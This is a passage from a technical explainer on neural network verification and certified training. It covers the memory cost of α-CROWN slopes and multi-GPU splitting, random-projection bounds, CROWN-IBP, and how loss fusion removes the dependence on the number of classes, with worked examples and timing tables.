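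The formula doesn't fit the measurements well. For four layers and two GPUs, it predicts a saving between 12.5% and 20% if C is between 1 and 4, but the measured saving was 34%. The weights of the four-layer network of width 4,096 take less than 0.3 GB, yet peak memory fell by 1.3 GB on each GPU, so most of the saving cannot come from dividing the weights.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference partly to auto_LiRPA's graph-building buffers, which the split version avoids. If so, a single-GPU program that avoided those buffers could probably get much of the same saving.

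Convolutional networks gain much less from this method because their weights take up very little memory compared with the coefficients.

### The slopes as parameters

When a verifier optimizes its bounds, it must also store the alpha parameters, which are the adjustable slopes of the lower lines. Adjusting these slopes cannot produce a false proof as long as they stay between 0 and 1. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, moves each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any slope that leaves the range to the nearer endpoint.

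The network in the first section's worked example has a neuron p₂ whose slope affects the lower bound on the output. That bound was −42 with slope 0 and −66 with slope 1. With the ranges of q₁ and q₂ fixed, a slope α gives

−42 + 16.5α for α up to about 0.08, and −38.5 − 27.5α beyond that.

The best slope is therefore about 0.08, and it raises the bound to −40.7. For the lower bound on q₂, the best slope for the same neuron is 0. The best slope for one quantity can loosen the bound on another, so α-CROWN normally keeps a separate set of slopes for each quantity it bounds.

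It also keeps separate slopes for every image in the batch. The number of stored slopes is thus the product of the number of layers a backward pass goes through, the number of quantities being bounded, the batch size, and the number of neurons per layer. By default, auto_LiRPA optimizes the slopes with Adam, which stores two running averages for each slope, and saves a copy of the best slopes found so far. Counting the gradient as well, one slope can take up the space of five numbers.

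According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), T optimization steps also add the time of T full backward passes. MathWorks lists 100 steps as the default for α-CROWN in α,β-CROWN.

### Thousands of subproblems

The batch can become very large when a verifier uses branch-and-bound, a search that splits the problem into cases when a single set of bounds fails. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates one case where the neuron's input is at least zero and another where it is negative. The neuron is stable in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. If the bounds still fail for either case, the verifier splits that case again.

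A GPU can process many of these subproblems together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes batches of tens of thousands of subproblems, which in that paper come from dividing the input region. All the subproblems share one set of weights, but each can have its own slopes.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested weight splitting in this setting on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons. Their first runs suggested a 27-fold advantage for two GPUs, but the comparison was unfair: the single-GPU program had enlarged its batches automatically, while the split version could not. They then made both programs process the same subproblems for ten rounds:

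| Batch size | Subproblems processed | Peak, one GPU | Peak, each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |

Splitting the weights across GPUs saved no memory, and exchanging them added about 4 MB. The weights take only about 1.5 MB, while Vorobyov and Ilyushin put the alpha parameters at about 1.5 GB for the larger batch.

That estimate nearly equals the measured peak, so it probably includes other data that grows with the batch. Between the two runs, peak memory rose by 0.37 MB per additional subproblem, enough to store about 60 numbers for each of the network's 1,536 hidden neurons. Some of these numbers are likely the optimizer's working copies and coefficients. Although the exact breakdown is unclear, the subproblems account for nearly all the memory.

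Two convolutional networks from VNN-COMP 2024 gave similar results. On the larger one, a CIFAR-100 residual network, the weights took about 95 MB and the alpha parameters more than 4 GB. Peak memory was 4,611 MB on one GPU and 4,642 MB on each of two. On the medium-sized network, splitting the weights reduced the peak from 960 to 930 MB.

### Keeping fewer slopes

Optimizing only the final bounds, which is auto_LiRPA's default, reduces memory the most. In the network with five layers of 1,000 neurons, each of the nine margins needs slopes for 4,000 hidden neurons, so one image needs 36,000 slopes, which take 144 kB. Optimizing the intermediate bounds too, with separate slopes for each hidden neuron being bounded, would add 6 million slopes, or 24 MB, for each side. Both figures assume that every neuron is unstable.

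The default produces somewhat looser bounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that optimizing the intermediate and final bounds together could give tighter results than linear programming with fixed intermediate bounds. Linear programming finds the best bound for a given set of relaxations but can't narrow the neuron ranges on which those relaxations depend.

Sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer also saves memory but loosens the bounds. MathWorks lists two further settings, both off by default. Before α-CROWN starts, one setting drops every class that plain CROWN has already ruled out, which reduces the number of quantities without weakening any proof still needed. The other turns off optimization for chosen operations, such as exponentials or max pooling.

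A program can also save memory by using CROWN's fixed slopes instead of alpha parameters, or by processing fewer subproblems at a time. In the MNIST test, reducing the batch from 4,096 to 512 subproblems cut peak memory by 86% on a single GPU. A smaller batch doesn't change the slopes available to each subproblem, but the search needs more batches to cover the same number of subproblems.

### Dividing the search

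Branch-and-bound is a more natural use for several GPUs because its subproblems are largely independent. Each GPU can keep a full copy of the weights and work on its own subproblems, which divides the alpha parameters among the GPUs without splitting any matrix. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list this as future work, along with splitting the alpha parameters directly.

Later work has used several GPUs for such searches. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks against attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount. It divides the possible sets of changed pixels into many subproblems and computes linear bounds for each. The main experiments divided the work into batches among parallel workers, using four GPUs. For attacks on up to five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier method.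 The gain comes mostly from dividing the problem better. Parallel workers make such a search faster, but the matrices for each subproblem still have to fit on one GPU.

VNN-COMP gives developers little reason to spread one computation over several devices. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists three types of machine that teams could choose. Two had a single GPU, with 16 or 24 GB of memory, and the third had no GPU. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU.

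Evidence on splitting the matrices is limited. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used at most two GPUs, and the wide networks in their weight-splitting tests had hidden layers of equal width. Unequal widths would change the ratio of weights to coefficients, and therefore the saving. No published work appears to have tested their methods on more GPUs or split the alpha parameters of a single subproblem.

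## How was the cost of training cut before loss fusion?

Certified training computes far more bounds than verification does. Every update changes the weights, so the program can't reuse earlier bounds when it returns to an image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a schedule of 3,200 epochs (passes through the training set) processes 160 million images, counting repeats. Training also needs the gradient of the bound, so the program has to keep the bound's coefficient matrices in memory.

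Between 2017 and 2019, researchers reduced the memory and time needed for training, first by estimating the most computationally intensive terms of the bound with random vectors, and later by switching to IBP for the hidden layers.

### Training on a bound

Ordinary training of a classifier minimizes the cross-entropy loss. If the true class leads the other classes by margins f₁, f₂ and so on, this loss is

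log(1 + exp(−f₁) + exp(−f₂) + …).

The loss falls as the margins grow, so replacing each margin with its lower bound gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole region. Certified training minimizes this upper bound, called the robust loss.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deep ReLU networks this way. Once straight lines enclose every ReLU, finding the smallest possible margin is a linear program, and any valid solution to its dual problem gives a lower bound on that margin. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution, so they didn't need a linear programming solver. Like Fast-Lin, their method makes the lower line of each unstable neuron parallel to its upper line.

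### One pass per pixel and per unstable neuron

With parallel lines, the output of an unstable neuron is sz plus an unknown error between 0 and t, where s = u/(u − l) is the slope of both lines and t = −sl. Everything else in the network is linear. A margin is therefore a linear function of the pixels and these errors. If Aᵢ is its coefficient on pixel i and Bⱼ its coefficient on the error of neuron j, the lower bound is

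A x₀ + d − ε Σᵢ |Aᵢ| − Σⱼ tⱼ max(0, −Bⱼ).

One pass gives A x₀ + d. The two sums take much more computation, because the program must compute each coefficient separately before it can take absolute values or discard the positive ones. Wong and Kolter therefore sent one vector through the network for each input dimension, and another for each unstable neuron, starting from that neuron's layer. Forward mode, described earlier, needs only the vectors for the inputs, but it adds up the errors as IBP would, whereas giving each error its own vector lets errors cancel.

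Computation grows quadratically with the number of hidden neurons, because an extra neuron can add a pass and makes other passes longer. It grows even faster when fully connected layers are widened, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Wong and Kolter's MNIST classifier had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with 4,804 hidden neurons. One image could require up to 784 + 4,804 = 5,588 passes, although many of them covered only part of the network.

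Training this classifier for 100 epochs took about five hours on one Titan X GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, the bounds failed to prove a correct and unchanging label for 5.82% of the test images (the verified error), compared with 100% for a normally trained network. Wong and Kolter considered the method "completely infeasible" for ImageNet and suggested random projections as one way to reduce the computation.

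### Estimating a sum with random vectors

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) replaced the separate passes with a fixed number of random vectors. They drew the entries from the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces very large values much more often than the normal distribution. Half of all draws lie between −1 and 1, so the median absolute value is 1.

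The method works because multiplying independent standard Cauchy variables by fixed coefficients and adding the results gives another Cauchy variable, whose scale is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This scale is the ℓ₁ norm used in the bound, so the median absolute value of many such random sums estimates the norm.

Take the coefficients (3, −1, 2), whose ℓ₁ norm is 6, and suppose we draw five random vectors:

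| Random vector | Product with (3, −1, 2) | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −1.2, 0.9) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| (−2.1, 0.3, −0.5) | −7.6 | 7.6 |
| (0.2, 0.7, −0.6) | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| (1.1, −0.8, 1.0) | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| (−0.3, 5.6, 14.2) | 21.9 | 21.9 |

The median is 6.1, close to the true value. The average is 8.2 because of the one very large draw. Averaging more draws wouldn't help, since a Cauchy distribution has no mean.

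A program can compute these products without knowing the coefficients. It sends the random numbers through the network in place of the pixels, replacing each unstable ReLU with multiplication by s and leaving out the biases. Each neuron's value is then the product of the random vector with that neuron's coefficients, so a few random vectors give estimates for every neuron. This works because the two lines bounding each unstable ReLU are parallel. In CROWN, the slope at a ReLU depends on the sign of the coefficient, which differs from row to row, so one vector couldn't be used for all the rows.

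The error term depends only on the negative coefficients. Their absolute values add up to half the difference between the ℓ₁ norm and the sum of all the coefficients, which for (3, −1, 2) is (6 − 4)/2 = 1. The program estimates the norm with random vectors scaled by the largest errors t, and gets the sum from one more vector.

Wong and colleagues normally used 50 random vectors for the input and for each hidden layer. For their larger CIFAR-10 network, with six hidden layers and 62,464 hidden neurons, that makes about 50 + 6 × 51 = 356 passes per image. The exact method could need 3,072 + 62,464 = 65,536 passes. The number of random vectors stays the same when the layers get wider, so the total cost grows only in proportion to the cost of one pass. Memory use also falls, because gradients flow back only through the entries that are medians.

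In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory on a Titan X at a little over 50,000 hidden neurons. With random vectors, the same GPU handled 4.2 million neurons in under a second.

### Why the estimate is not a proof

A median of random draws falls below the true norm about half the time, and the computed "lower bound" can then be higher than the true minimum. Suppose a margin is 0.5 at the original image, its coefficients are (3, −1, 2), and ε is 0.1. The true minimum is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so an attacker can change the label. If the median is 4.2, the estimated bound is 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08, which looks like a proof that the label is safe.

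With r random vectors, the median has a relative standard error of roughly π/(2√r), which is 22% with 50 vectors and 50% with 10. Training can work despite errors this large because the gradients only have to be useful on average, and it keeps drawing new vectors. On MNIST, training with 10 vectors gave about the same test results as exact training. Each epoch took less than a minute on a GTX 1080 Ti, and training used under 700 MB of memory.

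A proof for a test image requires the exact bound. Wong and colleagues could compute it after training, when the program no longer had to store anything for gradients. For networks too large for that, they derived a bound that holds with a chosen probability, using a geometric mean instead of the median. A certificate for the small MNIST network combines 6,572 estimates, all of which must hold. To reach 99% confidence, each estimate takes the largest of ten geometric means, computed from 200 random vectors apiece, and adds a safety margin of about 28%. The input alone therefore requires 2,000 vectors, while the exact method needs only 784 passes for the pixels, so the probabilistic bound is useful only for larger inputs.

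The next table gives training times and exact verified errors for networks trained with 50 random vectors. The MNIST results use ε = 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 results use ε = 2/255.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Time per epoch | Test error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 4,804 | 74 s | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST, large | 28,064 | 667 s | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 6,244 | 48 s | 38.91% | 52.75% |
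| CIFAR-10, large | 62,464 | 466 s | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,685 s | 31.72% | 46.11% |

The large CIFAR-10 network had about ten times as many neurons as the small one and took about ten times as long per epoch, as expected if time grows linearly with the number of neurons. Exact training of the small MNIST network gave a verified error of 4.48%, so using random vectors raised the error by about half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier verified error at this ε was 80%.

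Training was still slow. Training the residual network for 60 epochs took about 28 hours. The method also did poorly on larger distortions. At ε = 8/255, the residual network's verified error was 78.22%, and it misclassified 71.33% of the unmodified images.

### Intervals for the hidden layers

Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues showed that training with IBP alone could give much lower verified errors at large ε, but the training was unstable. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined IBP with linear bound propagation in a method called CROWN-IBP.

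When IBP computes the ranges of the hidden neurons, only the margins need a backward pass, so the time falls from O(Nc) to O(Kc). DM-large, the biggest network tested, has roughly 230,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 if its filters are padded to preserve the resolution. The number of rows therefore falls from that figure to nine, one for each wrong class. The backward pass also starts from a small fully connected layer, so a GPU can carry the rows through the convolutions with standard operations.

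Unlike the random vectors, CROWN-IBP gives true bounds during training. They are looser than full CROWN's, but training adjusts the weights to tighten the bounds.

### Moving from linear bounds to intervals

During training, CROWN-IBP mixes two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound).

Both bounds are valid, so any weighted average with β between 0 and 1 is valid too. In the worked example, where IBP gave −56 and the backward pass gave −42, β = 0.5 would give −49. After a warm-up with ordinary training, the program gradually raises ε from zero to its target while lowering β from 1 to 0, so training ends with IBP alone.

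Linear bounds are most useful at the start of training. IBP bounds on an untrained or normally trained network are so loose that the robust loss is little help in optimizing the network. The tighter linear bounds keep the loss in a reasonable range while the network learns weights that suit IBP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the average difference between the two bounds was large early in the schedule and close to zero by the end.

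Across eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, the worst verified error with IBP was 97.93%, so training had essentially failed. With CROWN-IBP and the same weight on the ordinary loss, the worst was 76.66%.

Training ends with IBP because linear bounds, though usually tighter, can be much looser on networks trained with IBP. For one small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 10.68% with IBP bounds, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bounds. The lower lines of both linear methods can fall below zero, as in the worked example with slope 1.

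Training on linear bounds also seems to restrict the network too much at large ε. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with the random-vector method, the weights of its second convolutional layer didn't grow. At about ε = 0.2, those weights began to shrink and the verified error began to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. The researchers conjecture that the optimizer tightens linear bounds by shrinking the weights, which leaves the network too little capacity to classify well.

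At small ε this restriction does less harm, and linear bounds can beat IBP. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, β was therefore kept at 1 throughout.

The table compares the best verified errors of single networks. The random-vector results come from Wong and colleagues, who used different networks, and the other two rows come from DM-large.

| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
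|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 3.67% | 43.10% | 46.11% | 78.22% |
| IBP | 2.75% | 8.47% | 55.19% | 70.81% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.24% | 7.02% | 46.03% | 66.94% |

CROWN-IBP matched the random-vector method at ε = 2/255, where IBP was weak, and did better than both methods at ε = 8/255.

### Training times and hardware

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also timed complete training runs. They used one RTX 2080 Ti GPU with 11 GB of memory, except for DM-large, which they trained on four.

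| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | 50 random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two narrow convolutional layers | 4 min | 6 min | 28 min |
| MNIST, three wide convolutional layers | 17 min | 61 min | 45 h |
| CIFAR-10, two narrow convolutional layers | 12 min | 19 min | 40 min |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 23 min | 69 min | 14 h |
| CIFAR-10, DM-large | 11 h | 25 h | Not reported |

CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP, well below the factor of nine or ten expected from the number of classes. The ratio is lower because the backward pass runs only while ε is rising and uses the GPU more fully than IBP does. The random-vector method took up to 156 times as long as IBP, partly because it sometimes needed smaller batches to fit into memory.

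For their main CIFAR-10 results with CROWN-IBP, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 32 cores of Google's TPU chips and trained for 3,200 epochs, increasing ε during 1,600 of them. Xu and colleagues wrote that such a system has up to 512 GB of memory. The CROWN-IBP system probably had half that, because it used an older TPU version with half the memory of its successor.

Training ran on TPUs mainly to match the setup of the earlier IBP experiments. CROWN-IBP reached a verified error of 67.11% at ε = 8/255 on four GPUs with 44 GB of memory in total, compared with 66.94% on the TPUs.

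### The number of classes

CROWN-IBP's time and memory still scale with the number of classes, K. This was manageable for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, but Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 200, and the full ImageNet has 1,000.

Memory grows by the same factor. The table shows the size of one coefficient matrix at a layer of 65,536 neurons, and training stores at least one for every layer.

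| Dataset | Classes K | Backward pass, compared with one ordinary pass | One matrix, one image | One matrix, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | About 10 times | 2.6 MB | 0.7 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | About 200 times | 52 MB | 13 GB |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | About 1,000 times | 262 MB | 67 GB |

The random-vector method largely avoids this factor because each vector gives an estimate for every output at once, but it needs hundreds of passes even with ten classes. In 2020, Xu and colleagues removed the factor from CROWN-IBP training with loss fusion, which bounds the loss itself as a single output.

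## How does loss fusion remove the dependence on the number of classes?

Loss fusion treats the training loss as the network's only output, so the backward pass carries a single row. CROWN-IBP computes a separate bound on each of the K − 1 margins, but certified training uses these bounds only to compute a single loss value per image.

### The loss as an output

If fᵢ is the margin of the true class over wrong class i, the cross-entropy loss is log S, where

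S = 1 + Σᵢ exp(−fᵢ).

The 1 comes from the true class, whose margin over itself is zero. CROWN-IBP bounds the loss by inserting a lower bound on every fᵢ into this formula.

Xu and colleagues instead add the exponentials and the sum to the computational graph and compute an upper bound on S itself. Since auto_LiRPA handles general graphs, it can treat the exponential like any other curved activation function. The computation has four steps:

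1. IBP gives a range for every hidden neuron and every margin.
2. For each wrong class, write t = −f, with range [l, u]. The program bounds exp(t) from above by its chord, the straight line through the curve's two endpoints: exp(t) ≤ exp(l) + s(t − l), with slope s = (exp(u) − exp(l))/(u − l).
3. Adding the chords gives an upper bound on S that is linear in the margins. Its coefficients form one row, which the program carries back to the input as usual.
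4. Concretization turns the row into a number S̄, and log S̄ is an upper bound on the loss.

The exponential curves upwards, so its chord is the lowest straight line that stays above it over the whole range. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the program can apply it directly to S̄ at the end, without a linear bound.

The fused row starts as a weighted sum of the rows that CROWN-IBP would propagate separately, with the chord slopes as weights. Classes that come close to beating the true class have steep chords, so they get much larger weights than classes far behind. As ε shrinks to zero, each slope approaches exp(−fᵢ), and dividing the row by S gives the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

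The time for the backward pass falls from O(Kc) to O(c). The cost c still depends on the number of classes, because the last layer has one score per class, but the same is true of an ordinary forward pass. Memory also falls by a factor of K. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 256 images, the coefficients on a layer of 65,536 neurons shrink from 67 GB to 67 MB. According to Xu and colleagues, no earlier method could compute a tight linear-relaxation bound with the same asymptotic cost as IBP.

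### A three-class example

Loss fusion can also give a tighter bound on the loss. Suppose a classifier has three classes and one input x between −1 and 1, and the true class leads the other two by margins 1 + x and 1 − x. Then

S = 1 + exp(−1 − x) + exp(−1 + x).

Each margin has a minimum of 0. Inserting both minimums gives S ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the older route bounds the loss by log 3 = 1.099. But the first margin is 0 only at x = −1 and the second only at x = 1, so no single input gives both minimums.

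With loss fusion, both exponents range over [−2, 0]. The chord there has slope (1 − exp(−2))/2 = 0.432 and passes through 1 at t = 0, so exp(t) ≤ 1 + 0.432t. Applying it to both exponents gives

S ≤ 1 + [1 + 0.432(−1 − x)] + [1 + 0.432(−1 + x)] = 2.135.

The x terms cancel, and the loss is at most log 2.135 = 0.759. The loss reaches this bound at x = −1 and x = 1, where both exponents are at the ends of their range and the chord touches the curve. Between these two inputs the chord overestimates S. At x = 0, for example, S is only 1.736.

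The gain arises because the worst input can differ from class to class. With only two classes there is a single margin, so both methods give the same bound if they use the same tight range for it.

### Theorem 3

Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the older one when both use the same ranges for the hidden neurons and the margins. Writing f̲ᵢ for the numerical lower bound on margin i, their Theorem 3 is

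max L ≤ log S̄ ≤ log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−f̲ᵢ)),

where L is the loss and the maximum is over the allowed inputs.

The first inequality holds because L = log S and the logarithm is increasing. For the second, the proof rewrites the older route as a linear bound on S that uses a flat line for each exponential, because replacing a margin by its lower bound is the same as replacing exp(t) by its largest value, the constant exp(u). The chord meets this flat line at t = u and lies below it everywhere else in the range. Every exponential enters S with weight +1, so the bound uses only lines that lie above the exponentials. All other relaxations are the same, so the route with the chords should give the smaller bound.

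The main text of an early version of the paper calls S̄ a lower bound on S, but the argument needs an upper bound, which the appendix proves. In the three-class example, the best lower bound on S is 1.736. Its logarithm is 0.551, but some inputs produce a loss of 0.759, so training on the lower bound would not limit the worst-case loss.

### When the interval ranges are wide

The theorem doesn't show that loss fusion is tighter than CROWN-IBP, because in practice the two methods use different margin ranges, as Xu and colleagues note in a remark after the proof. CROWN-IBP gets its lower bounds on the margins from a backward pass. Loss fusion needs margin ranges before its backward pass can start, so it takes them from IBP. These ranges are usually wider, which raises the chords.

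In the three-class example, suppose IBP loses some correlations in earlier layers and returns a wider range for both margins, while a backward pass still finds the exact margins 1 + x and 1 − x. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the loss, whose true maximum is 0.759.

| IBP range of each margin | IBP alone | Loss fusion | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 1.099 | 0.759 | 1.099 |
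| [−0.5, 2.5] | 1.458 | 1.005 | 1.099 |
| [−1, 3] | 1.862 | 1.327 | 1.099 |
| [−2, 4] | 2.759 | 2.129 | 1.099 |

Loss fusion is tighter than CROWN-IBP until the IBP range extends about 0.66 beyond the true range on each side. It is tighter than IBP alone in every row.

When the ranges are very wide, loss fusion keeps little of the benefit of the backward pass. For the ReLU network in the first section, IBP bounded the output f within [−56, 32], and the backward pass raised the lower bound to −42. If f is the only margin of a two-class classifier, the loss is log(1 + exp(−f)), which is almost exactly −f when the loss is this large. IBP therefore bounds the loss by 56 and CROWN-IBP by 42. Loss fusion draws its chord for t = −f over [−32, 56]. The backward pass bounds t by 42, which is 74/88 of the way along the chord, so the bound on S is about 0.84 × exp(56). Its logarithm, the bound on the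 loss, is 55.8.

So a large improvement in the margin lowers the loss only slightly, because the chord is straight and the logarithm turns the factor of 0.84 into a reduction of 0.17. The chord stays close to the exponential when the range is narrow. For a range of width w, the chord exceeds the exponential at the midpoint by a relative error of roughly w²/8, which is about 3% for w = 0.5. Increasing ε gradually during training helps keep the ranges narrow while the network adapts.

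The same network shows that Theorem 3 also depends on the choice of lower lines for the ReLUs. With the area rule, the backward pass gave a lower bound of −66, worse than IBP's −56. So t can be as high as 66, which is outside the range for which the program drew the chord, and there the chord lies above the flat line. The fused bound on the loss is 56.1, slightly worse than the 56 from IBP alone, although both use the same ranges. Lower lines of slope 0 prevent this, because the backward pass then never gives a looser margin than IBP does. The theorem as stated doesn't include this condition.

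### How programs implement it

In auto_LiRPA, loss fusion is an option for the object that computes the bounds. According to the documentation, the object then includes the loss function and outputs the loss instead of the class scores. The labels become an input to the graph because the margins depend on the true class.

CTRAIN, a separate library for certified training, uses auto_LiRPA to compute bounds both with and without loss fusion. In the older method, without loss fusion, CTRAIN's *crown* module builds a matrix that turns class scores into margins and passes it to auto_LiRPA as the list of quantities to bound. CTRAIN's *util* module then computes the loss from K − 1 lower bounds per image. With loss fusion, the *crown* module passes the labels along with the image instead of this matrix, and the loss is computed from one upper bound per image.

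The exponentials could overflow if a program computed them directly. The largest number that an ordinary 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or exp(88.7), so a margin with an interval lower bound below −89 would already be too much. Software for ordinary training faces the same problem with large class scores. The standard solution subtracts the largest exponent M before taking exponentials and adds it back after the logarithm:

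log Σᵢ exp(tᵢ) = M + log Σᵢ exp(tᵢ − M).

In a Calvin University notebook, both sides of this identity equal 2.0323 for one set of class scores and 1.6507 for another.

CTRAIN does the equivalent for bounds. It takes the logarithm of the upper bound and adds max_input, a number it reads from the exponential's node in the graph. This number is probably the largest upper limit of any exponent for that image, since subtracting it would keep every exponential at or below 1. For the ReLU network above, M would be 56, and the chord would run from exp(−88) to 1 instead of from exp(−32) to exp(56). The shift multiplies the curve and its chord by the same constant, so it doesn't change the bound, apart from rounding.

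Fused training can still move gradually from linear bounds to intervals, as CROWN-IBP does. The unfused version averages two lower bounds on each margin. With loss fusion, CTRAIN instead averages two upper bounds on the sum of exponentials, one from the backward pass and one from IBP, and then takes the logarithm. If the bounds are far apart, the larger one dominates the average. For example, an equal mix of exp(10) and exp(20) has a logarithm of 19.3, whereas averaging the exponents would give 15. Once the weight β on the linear bound falls below 0.00001, CTRAIN skips the backward pass and uses IBP alone.

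### What stays the same

Loss fusion shortens only the final backward pass. The hidden neurons still get their ranges from IBP, so any looseness that builds up there affects the lines for every later ReLU. Using full CROWN for these ranges would bring back the O(Nc) computation, which is far larger than what loss fusion removes. Computing the margin ranges with a backward pass would give better chords but bring back a row for every wrong class.

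A bound on the loss also gives less information about robustness than a bound on each margin. If the upper bound on the loss is below log 2, or 0.693, then S is below 2, so the exponential for each wrong class is below 1. Every margin is therefore positive, which proves that the label never changes. But a larger bound doesn't show that any margin can be negative. If the margins in the three-class example were 1.1 + x and 1.1 − x, both would always be at least 0.1, so the classifier would be robust. Yet S would reach 2.03, so even the exact maximum of the loss would be above log 2.

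The test gets stricter as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes and equal margins, S stays below 2 only if every margin exceeds log 999 (about 6.9), while robustness requires only that each margin be positive.

Programs therefore train with the fused loss but bound the margins when they test the network. CTRAIN's *CROWN IBP* wrapper keeps two versions of the bounded network, one that outputs the loss and one that outputs class scores. Xu and colleagues computed their verified errors on image classifiers with IBP, which bounds all the margins in a single forward pass.

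## How close to interval training does loss fusion come in practice?

In tests by Xu and colleagues, a training epoch with loss fusion took about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as with IBP alone and used 1.5 to 1.7 times as much memory. The two methods have the same asymptotic complexity, but loss fusion adds a backward pass, whose coefficients take up memory during training.

### Time and memory at a fixed batch size

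Xu and colleagues ran these tests on four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs with 44 GB of memory in total. Their simplest network, CNN-7, has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. The other three are standard image classifiers with more complicated connections between layers. All methods used batches of 256 images on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the time per epoch and the memory used.

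| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB | 33 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 22 s, 6.6 GB | 54 s, 16.8 GB | Out of memory | 91 s, 27.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 19 s, 7.2 GB | 44 s, 13.5 GB | Out of memory | 75 s, 22.0 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 15 s, 4.7 GB | 32 s, 11.3 GB | 133 s, 43.7 GB | 56 s, 18.6 GB |
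| Tiny-ImageNet, CNN-7 | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | Out of memory | 163 s, 10.6 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 135 s, 8.6 GB | 319 s, 20.6 GB | Out of memory | 514 s, 34.8 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | Out of memory | 636 s, 39.1 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 93 s, 4.3 GB | 191 s, 7.1 GB | Out of memory | 338 s, 11.7 GB |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, loss fusion halved the memory for CNN-7 and cut the time by 40%. The saving wasn't larger because the IBP pass takes the same time either way, and a GPU handles ten rows more efficiently than one. Loss fusion makes a bigger difference with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, where none of the four networks could train without it at this batch size.

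Compared with IBP, loss fusion slows a full training run less than it slows a single epoch with linear bounds, because only 800 of the 2,000 epochs in the CIFAR-10 schedule, those in which ε rises, use these bounds. At the speeds in the table, training CNN-7 takes about 14.5 hours with loss fusion, 12.1 hours with IBP and 19.6 hours with CROWN-IBP without loss fusion. Loss fusion therefore takes about a fifth longer than IBP.

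### The largest batch that fits

Xu and colleagues also timed each method with the largest batch that fit in memory. The next table gives the time per epoch on Tiny-ImageNet, with the batch size in brackets.

| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 22 s (3,600) | 57 s (1,100) | 4,344 s (12) | 98 s (600) |
| ResNeXt | 22 s (3,200) | 59 s (900) | 5,581 s (12) | 119 s (500) |
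| DenseNet | 51 s (800) | 224 s (240) | Out of memory | 475 s (120) |
| WideResNet | 98 s (600) | 371 s (200) | Out of memory | 605 s (110) |

For CNN-7 on Tiny-ImageNet, loss fusion made an epoch 44 times faster. The dataset has 100,000 training images, so an epoch takes about 8,300 steps with batches of 12, the size used without loss fusion, and 167 steps with batches of 600, the size used with it. Each step took about half a second at either size. The smaller batches are slower overall because 12 images can't use the GPUs fully and the program updates the weights 50 times as often per epoch.

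More memory would remove only part of this gap, because CROWN-IBP without loss fusion also does more arithmetic. It carries about 200 rows per image, so even a batch of 12 has 2,400 rows, compared with 600 for the larger batch with loss fusion. On CIFAR-10, the extra rows added 18 to 23 seconds per epoch for CNN-7. Scaling this to 200 classes, twice as many images and the larger 56 × 56 crops suggests that an epoch would still take 2,500 to 3,000 seconds with large batches, though this estimate is rough because it extrapolates from ten classes.

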